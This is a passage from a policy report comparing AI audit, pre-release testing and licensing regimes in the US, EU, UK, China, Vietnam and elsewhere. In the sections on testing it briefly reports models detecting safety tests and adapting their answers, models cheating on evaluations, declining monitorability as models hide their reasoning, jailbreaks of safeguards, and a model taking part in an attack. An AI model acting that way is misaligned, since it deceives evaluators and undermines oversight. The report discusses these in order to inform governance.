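The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test and doesn't have to disclose its decision. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool or has ignored its duty, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with a ratio of 0.70 also has a strong reason to decide that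 the law doesn't apply, because publishing the number could help a rejected applicant sue.

New York City missed potential violations of its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible department had relied on complaints and received only two in that time. When the comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had reviewed the practices of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

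| Reviewer of the same 32 companies | Cases of non-compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| City department | 1 | 3% |
| State comptroller | At least 17 potential cases | At least 53% |

The comptroller's cases were only potential breaches, but differences of judgement are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most breaches.

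For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the audits and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers had decided much of what it meant among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, which may be split between an employer and its software vendor.

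Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. AISMA covers perhaps a dozen companies, and each must file a disclosure statement starting in 2027, so the attorney general can notice when an audit report is missing. The auditor has a right of access, and the state receives the report without having to look for it on a website. But neither law links the audit to any decision about the product. An Illinois developer whose auditor finds serious weaknesses can keep selling its model unless the state uses some other power to stop it.

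### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is more like AISMA, because it applies to a small number of very large technology companies. It requires platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including illegal content and threats to elections. An auditor, paid by the platform, then checks its compliance with each duty and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

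The EU's rules for these auditors are more detailed than Illinois's. A firm can't audit a platform if it sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and it can't sell them for 12 months after the audit. It can audit the same platform for at most ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. A separate regulation covers audit methods and requires a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute degree of confidence.

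The mandate produced audits, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Every large platform knew it was covered because the European Commission designates such platforms by name. Most hired large accounting firms, but the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia.

It is harder to tell whether the audits made the platforms safer. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data. The published audits can't have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. The audits may have led platforms to fix other problems, but the same platforms also faced Commission investigations and possible fines of up to 6 percent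 of global turnover, so the effects are difficult to separate.

The risk duties are hard to audit because they depend on judgement. A platform's measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but auditors have no agreed figure for how much election disinformation is too much. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few*, before the Act became law, that auditors chosen and paid by platforms could lose their independence. The limits on fees and length of service partly address this concern, but the platform still picks the firm. Illinois has the same problem with audits of catastrophic risk and has fewer rules to limit it.

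### Whether there are enough auditors

Opponents of audit mandates say nobody is ready to do the audits. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as a reason to build a framework for auditors first, which is roughly what SB 813 and AB 1405 do.

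The size of the shortage depends on how many companies the law covers. Suppose eight developers meet the Illinois test and each audit occupies ten people for four months:

8 × 10 × 4 = 320 person-months a year, or about 27 full-time auditors

That is a small profession, and there is money to pay for it. But these auditors could earn more at the laboratories, and some of the best-qualified candidates used to work there. A mandate covering every employer that uses a hiring tool, or every operator of a companion chatbot, would need far more auditors, and the trade groups' objection is much stronger in those cases.

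If governments wait for the profession to mature before requiring audits, few firms will train auditors, because no client will have to buy the work. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the law's signing and its first duty, which seems a fair compromise. The six companies in the White House accord gave themselves four weeks from the meeting on 3 December, and some of them will probably turn to firms they already use.

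The accounting profession has begun to respond. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, which represents American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents, and auditors repeat those tests every quarter. This should help businesses that buy AI agents, but checking for a hidden training run or a sabotaged safety test takes different skills. Anthropic has proposed that government also publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and arrange pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any single developer.

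### Shallow audits and false confidence

A bad audit can be worse than none if it leads people to stop looking for problems. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The risk is greatest under the White House accord, where a company could announce that it had passed an independent assessment without disclosing the scope or the report.

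Even a light audit can catch glaring failures, though, and false confidence is fairly easy to remedy. The law can require every public mention of an audit, not just the report, to state the audit's scope and level of assurance. AISMA partly does this by requiring the report to describe its methods and evidence, but the company's redactions and high-level summary could hide the audit's limits. SB 813 requires the state to post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which is sensible but easy for customers to miss.

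New York City's experience suggests a different danger, which is that the government itself may be falsely reassured. Hardly anyone could have been misled by audit reports that employers never published, but the city received only two complaints in two years under its audit law and could easily have concluded that employers were complying.

### Liability protection in exchange for an audit

Early versions of SB 813 offered developers legal protection as an incentive to undergo voluntary audits. A developer certified by a state-approved private body would have had a stronger defence if later sued over an injury or property damage. Supporters saw this as a fair exchange because companies would accept outside scrutiny and expert bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

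But this legal protection makes every weakness in the audit matter more. If the developer can choose among several certifiers, it will prefer the one most likely to approve it, and the victim then loses in court because the certifier was lenient. The protection would also be most valuable to the developer when the certifier had missed something serious. In that case, the injured person might get no compensation, though the certifier would still keep its fee.

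The final act drops the protection and provides that an audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can treat a thorough audit as a sign that the developer took care, and can discount a superficial one. The audit can also count against the developer, for instance if the auditor had warned it about the fault that caused the injury.

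That seems the better rule, though it has a drawback. Since California doesn't require an audit, a cautious company might avoid hiring an IVO so that there is no damaging report. A mandate like Illinois's removes that option. A legislature that prefers incentives to mandates could offer limited protection only for deep audits, and withdraw it if the company had hidden evidence or ignored a warning.

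### Different rules in different states

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, objects that state audit laws will create different rules in different states. TechNet makes the same argument in opposing SB 813, citing a proposal for independent verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It warns that a developer could face several definitions of best practice, some of them technically incompatible, with no clear gain in safety.

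Overlapping audit requirements are so far more a risk than a present burden, because only Illinois, of the three states with frontier-AI laws, requires an audit. SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. Even three separate audits a year would probably cost less than 1 percent of a large developer's revenue.

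The objection becomes serious if states set conflicting requirements for the same test. One state might require an auditor to examine a model with its safety filters off, while another might accept only tests of the version on sale. States could avoid most of these conflicts by recognising one another's auditors and agreeing on a common report, with a short annex for each state's own duties. A single federal standard would be simpler, and several bills in Congress would use federally approved IVOs. But until Congress passes such a standard, overriding the state laws would leave the Joint Commitment as the main audit requirement for American developers, and it doesn't define who counts as an auditor or set enforceable dates.

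## Government testing before release

A government can have its own staff test a model, usually in the weeks before its release, instead of relying on auditors chosen by the company. Unlike auditors, these testers don't normally check the company's records or practices. A bad result doesn't necessarily block the release, whereas refusing a licence would. If officials find that a model can help someone break into a power company's network, they can warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer can still release the model unless some other law lets officials intervene.

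### What the testers do

The best-known testers, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, both depend on developers' cooperation. CAISI first announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

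Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to attack a computer system, evaluators can't tell how skilled it is at doing so. Testing it without the refusals shows them what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. Developers can use the findings to improve their products, but they don't have to.

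The British institute covers a wider range of risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Both bodies use red-teaming and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some benchmarks come from private companies. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed through a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

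No American or British law guarantees the testers a minimum amount of time. The announcement of CAISI's May agreements doesn't mention one either.

### Two published tests

In December 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. It included hacking puzzles, in which the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a practice system. The US institute used 40 public puzzles, and the British one used 47, including 32 that it had written and kept private. The British institute reported results for those at "apprentice" level.

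| Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, all 40 puzzles | 45% | 35% |
| UK institute, apprentice-level puzzles | 36% | 46% |

The same model came out ahead in one country's tests and behind in the other's. On 40 puzzles, a gap of ten percentage points is four puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can easily reverse a ranking. The institutes also cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Their report appeared about two weeks after o1 went on sale, and until then only officials and the developer could have used the findings.

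The UK institute has also measured how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That should deter casual users, but a determined group could still spend a day on the task. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

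### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set a new framework for federal testing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that he cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he disliked the text and feared it would hinder America's lead over China. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final order explicitly forbid that approach.

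Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
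4. The developer and the government can together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It doesn't name CAISI, whose parent institute, NIST, has only a consulting role.

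Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot base a licence on that section, but the order does not ban such requirements, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up a system for government review before release.

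### How federal review has worked since June

Within weeks of the order, the government intervened in releases by two developers. The Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which had to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The government restored access at the end of June, after weeks of negotiation.

While Anthropic's models were still blocked, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes an internal memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI publicly confirmed the restricted launch but objected to making government vetting the default, arguing that this kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July,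 about two weeks after the request became public.

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

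Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, summed up the June events as "So much for voluntary review". That is a fair description of June, because Anthropic was under an order and OpenAI knew what had just happened to Anthropic when it received its own request. The reports describe officials approving customers, but none shows that a model had to pass a test before release. Only one anonymous source supports the claim that approval became a standing requirement. The government can clearly delay a release, but the public record doesn't establish that every new frontier model needs its permission.

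### A secret procedure and a small testing body

The administration finished designing the voluntary tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

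Some secrecy is reasonable because the test questions need protecting from hackers and developers. It is harder to justify hiding procedural details such as how a developer applies, how long the review takes and who sees the result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only big companies have read the framework and that the government largely left out open-source developers. Smaller competitors therefore have to guess at a review that large laboratories can plan their launches around.

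Outsiders have had little success getting the documents. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CAISI has become less open too. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about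 an eighth of the British institute's. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so the center's whole annual budget would pay for at most ten.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Publishing results would help settle the matter, since outside researchers could compare them with their own.

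In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is a case for patching vulnerable systems before more people get a model that can attack them. But any delay leaves less time for testing by the British institute, which has a much larger budget and still publishes research.

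### The AI Safety Board bill

A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026, the day Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment.

Forty-five days sounds much longer than the executive order's 30, but the two periods end at different points. The order counts back from the date when a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. If those partners get the model three weeks before the public does, the government could have it for:

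30 + 21 = 51 days before public release

The more important difference is that the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer can offer two days or none. A fixed period in law would let evaluators plan their work and hire specialists.

Long access periods create a problem because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. If a developer changed its model on day 20 of a 45-day review, officials would have to decide whether to start again. Restarting would discourage late safety fixes, but continuing would mean reporting on a version that won't be released.

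### Whether the results still hold after release

Supporters of pre-release testing assume that a model will behave in use much as it did in the test. That assumption is safest when the test finds a danger, because a model that has planned a serious cyberattack once can probably do so again. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence, because a more skilled user or better tools may later bring out an ability that the evaluators missed.

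Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. Suppose evaluators give an agent 10,000 tasks and it never attacks another computer system. If its true rate of attack is p, the chance of seeing no attacks is:

(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, so testers can't confidently rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. If customers then gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 attacks a day. More test runs would lower the limit, but a short review can't match the scale of public use.

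The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test. OpenAI has said its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. Repeating the same test would not correct this, but more realistic tests might.

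Models can also cheat on a test, and an evaluator who looks only at the final scores could mistake cheating for skill. UK AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the count as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model's attempts to get round the problem triggered a security alert.

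In December 2026 UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the institute's own pre-release tests to track how well monitors could catch models behaving undesirably. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One reason, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

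This is a problem for evaluators, who use a model's visible reasoning to work out why it passed or failed. It also weakens the reply that monitoring after release will catch whatever the tests missed. But the institute could spot the trend only because it had tested a series of models, which is a good reason to keep testing before release.

Even an accurate test result applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested. The developer may later retrain the model, loosen its safeguards or connect it to new tools. A customer can also give it access to email, bank accounts or company servers that the test did not include.

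A review before release also does little to prevent harm from a model while its developer is using it internally. Officials had vetted GPT-5.6's early customers because of its cyber capabilities, but this could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running GPT-5.6 Sol when the model took part in the attack.

### The case for testing again after release

The Associated Press compares AI testing with the crash tests that American officials run on cars. Crash testing differs in that officials publish the data and use it to set national standards. Cars of the same design should also perform alike in a crash, whereas a developer can change an AI model for all its users overnight, so a test done in March may be a poor guide to the product on sale in June.

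UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into checks before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. CAISI's agreements already allow assessments after release. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs automated agents that look for misbehaviour, so it doesn't rely on a single round of tests.

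A sensible system would repeat a short set of tests after every substantial update, and a fuller set once or twice a year, or after a serious incident. Evaluators could run some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts, so that they see the product the public uses and the developer can't prepare a special version for them. They would still need privileged access to measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

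Repeated testing need not delay updates if the product stays on sale while the tests run. Developers could fairly object to waiting for officials each time, since they update their products constantly. The cost to government is a bigger obstacle. With a $10 million budget, CAISI would have to automate much of the work, and staff who retest old models have less time for new ones.

Testing after release can't replace testing before release, because some harm happens quickly and some releases are irreversible. If officials find a new danger in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it or take it offline. But once the developer has published the weights, other people will have copies, so a warning is fully useful only before release.

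## Where permission is already required

Government testers usually can't stop a release, but companies already need permission to sell some kinds of AI. The legal arrangements for this range roughly from those that give the state the least power to those that give it the most.

Under registration, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants sends a form to a ministry and can then start selling. Under self-declared conformity, it checks its own product against legal requirements and signs a statement that the product meets them. Under outside certification, an independent body must first confirm that the product meets the requirements. Under a licence, a public authority decides whether the company may sell the product and can later withdraw permission.

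| Arrangement | Who judges the product before sale | What happens if officials never reply |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nobody | The company can go ahead |
| Self-declared conformity | The company | The company can go ahead |
| Outside certification | An independent certifier | The company still needs the certifier's approval |
| Licence | A public authority | The company has to wait |

The last column is a better guide than the name a law uses, since a requirement called a "filing" can work as a licence. China's system is the main example.

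### China's registry and filing

China first regulated recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Since 1 March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has required companies to file any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Rules for generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment before a service opens to the public, and content consistent with "core socialist values", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

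*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes two filing tracks now in place. Algorithm filing covers what a service does to its users, while large-model filing covers the model itself, including its training data and safety measures.

The 2022 rules for algorithm filing look mild on paper. A provider files within ten working days of starting its service, and the CAC has 30 working days to issue a number or explain what is missing from the paperwork. Large-model filing is much more demanding. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public goes through roughly these steps:

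1. It tests the model and writes a security self-assessment.
2. It sends this to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Provincial officials review the documents, question the model themselves and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display. The service can then open.

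The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which *Boiling the Frog* (2026) lists among the requirements for generative services. The standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024 that set these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
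| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for either.

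The company runs these tests itself or hires someone to run them, so this part of the procedure resembles self-declaration. Officials then put questions to the model and can withhold the number, which makes the procedure a licence. Baidu, for example, showed Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after getting approval.

Approvals are now routine. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them in that year alone, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 in January and February, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records, and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 in March and April:

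748 + 48 + 72 = 868 services by the end of April 2026

These lists include only approved services, not applicants that failed, gave up or are still waiting, so nobody outside the CAC can work out how often it refuses. The lists do show that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year before they launch, although checking answers for forbidden content is easier than finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

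If an app simply calls a model that has already completed the filing, its maker only has to register with the local regulator. Pi and colleagues explain that registration is mainly for record-keeping and involves no substantive approval beforehand. By the end of April 2026, local offices had registered 530 such apps and functions. China therefore uses both ends of the four-step order, reviewing each model thoroughly but requiring only a form for each product that depends on it. This avoids examining the same model hundreds of times, but officials may miss dangers that arise when an app gives the model new tools.

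Pi and colleagues classify the system as pre-market approval, which seems right for public chatbots. Although the system is meant to restrain AI companies, Chinese officials also use it to promote the industry. The city of Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a very capable model on its own network without filing anything, a gap that American laws have also left partly open. Supervision continues after approval. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of a recent CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is more than ten times the number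 of approved services and registered apps combined, but the figure covers many kinds of violation, so it can't be used to count the products that had skipped the filing.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act takes its method from the EU's product safety law for goods such as toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which compares the system with the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

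The developer does all of this alone for most high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts. So the company with the software for ranking job applicants would assess its own product, and no official would have to approve it before the first sale.

Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. There are two main groups:

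- **Biometric systems**, such as software that identifies people by their faces. The developer can assess these itself if it fully applies official European standards (or common specifications from the Commission). Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- **AI in products that already need outside approval**, such as many medical devices. The assessment of the AI becomes part of the existing procedure for the product.

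Under the first rule, makers of biometric systems need outside certification while official standards are missing, but can certify their own systems once the standards exist. Introducing the standards will therefore reduce outside checking of one of the most sensitive uses of AI.

A notified body can refuse a certificate, or suspend or withdraw one if the system stops meeting the requirements. Certificates last up to four years for uses listed in the Act and up to five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not. These rules suit software that changes occasionally. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits AI agents, but they consider its approach arguably appropriate for traditional and generative AI.

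None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A system already on sale when the duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies extra time and also exempts more systems. A hiring tool launched in November 2027, before the new start date, could stay outside the rules for years.

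In the EU, general-purpose models need no prior approval. Even a developer that must notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk can release it without waiting for an answer, although the Commission can later demand restrictions or a recall. Once the high-risk rules apply, a small firm selling a hiring tool will have to complete a formal procedure before its first sale, while the developer of the underlying model will face no equivalent requirement.

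Other governments have also preferred to observe models without controlling their release. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had any power to act on their findings.

### Vietnam's testing duties

Vietnam adopted a similar scheme sooner. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a high- or medium-risk system into use.

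A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before use and again after any significant change. The Prime Minister draws up a list of the systems that an approved testing body must certify. Providers can assess other high-risk systems themselves or hire a testing body to do it. The government can therefore require outside certification for another type of system by adding it to the list, without going back to the legislature.

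Systems in use before March 2026 must comply with the law by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. A foreign company whose system needs certification must also have a business presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, so officials have someone to hold responsible.

As in the EU, the provider first decides how risky its system is. A company that wrongly calls its hiring tool low-risk would skip the notification and the tests, and officials might learn of the tool only after a complaint.

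### Medical devices in the United States

American regulators have licensed AI in medicine for years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most software that helps diagnose or treat disease before anyone can sell it. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries by July 2025, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, where programs read scans.

A developer can use one of three routes:

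| Route | What the developer must show | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale | 90 days |
| De Novo | A new type of device has low or moderate risk, which suitable controls can manage | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | There is reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel |

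The targets exclude time the FDA spends waiting for the company to answer questions, so the total wait is longer. For 510(k) applications, the agency currently aims for an average total wait of 112 days.

The first stroke-detection program shows how the routes connect. In February 2018 the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It was a new type of device, so Viz.ai used the De Novo route and submitted a study of 300 scans that compared the program with two neuroradiologists. Competitors could then use the easier 510(k) route by showing that their programs were equivalent to Viz.ai's.

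More than nine in ten AI medical devices have gone through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. The FDA can therefore clear a device for its similarity to an earlier one, which it cleared for its similarity to another, with little new evidence from patients at each step. A 2025 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices then authorised, about 6 percent, and that over two-fifths of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls show that authorised devices can still have faults, though some may be minor, and the figures don't measure how many bad products the FDA kept off the market.

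The FDA has also dealt with developers wanting to keep changing their products, which is a problem for every form of prior approval for AI. Under a 2022 law, a company can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can retrain its model within the plan's limits without a new application.

The main gap is that a product's regulatory status depends on what the developer sells it for. A program marketed to find tumours needs clearance, but a general chatbot usually doesn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Software that only drafts a doctor's notes generally isn't a medical device. When a developer builds a general-purpose model into a device, the FDA reviews the device for its stated purpose, not everything the model can do.

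### The June 2026 export order

A medical developer knows the FDA's criteria and roughly how long a decision takes. Anthropic knew neither when the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

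On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order arrived at 5:21 pm that day. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

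The department has confirmed the letter too. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, answered questions about it at a congressional hearing in July, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every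 model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. That is a strong point if correct, but it comes from the company under investigation, and the letter gave no technical explanation to check it against.

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages:

- **26 June:** It exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
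- **30 June:** It lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, citing a letter that Reuters saw, that the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. A temporary licence requirement thus led to lasting conditions that are not in any statute or published rule.

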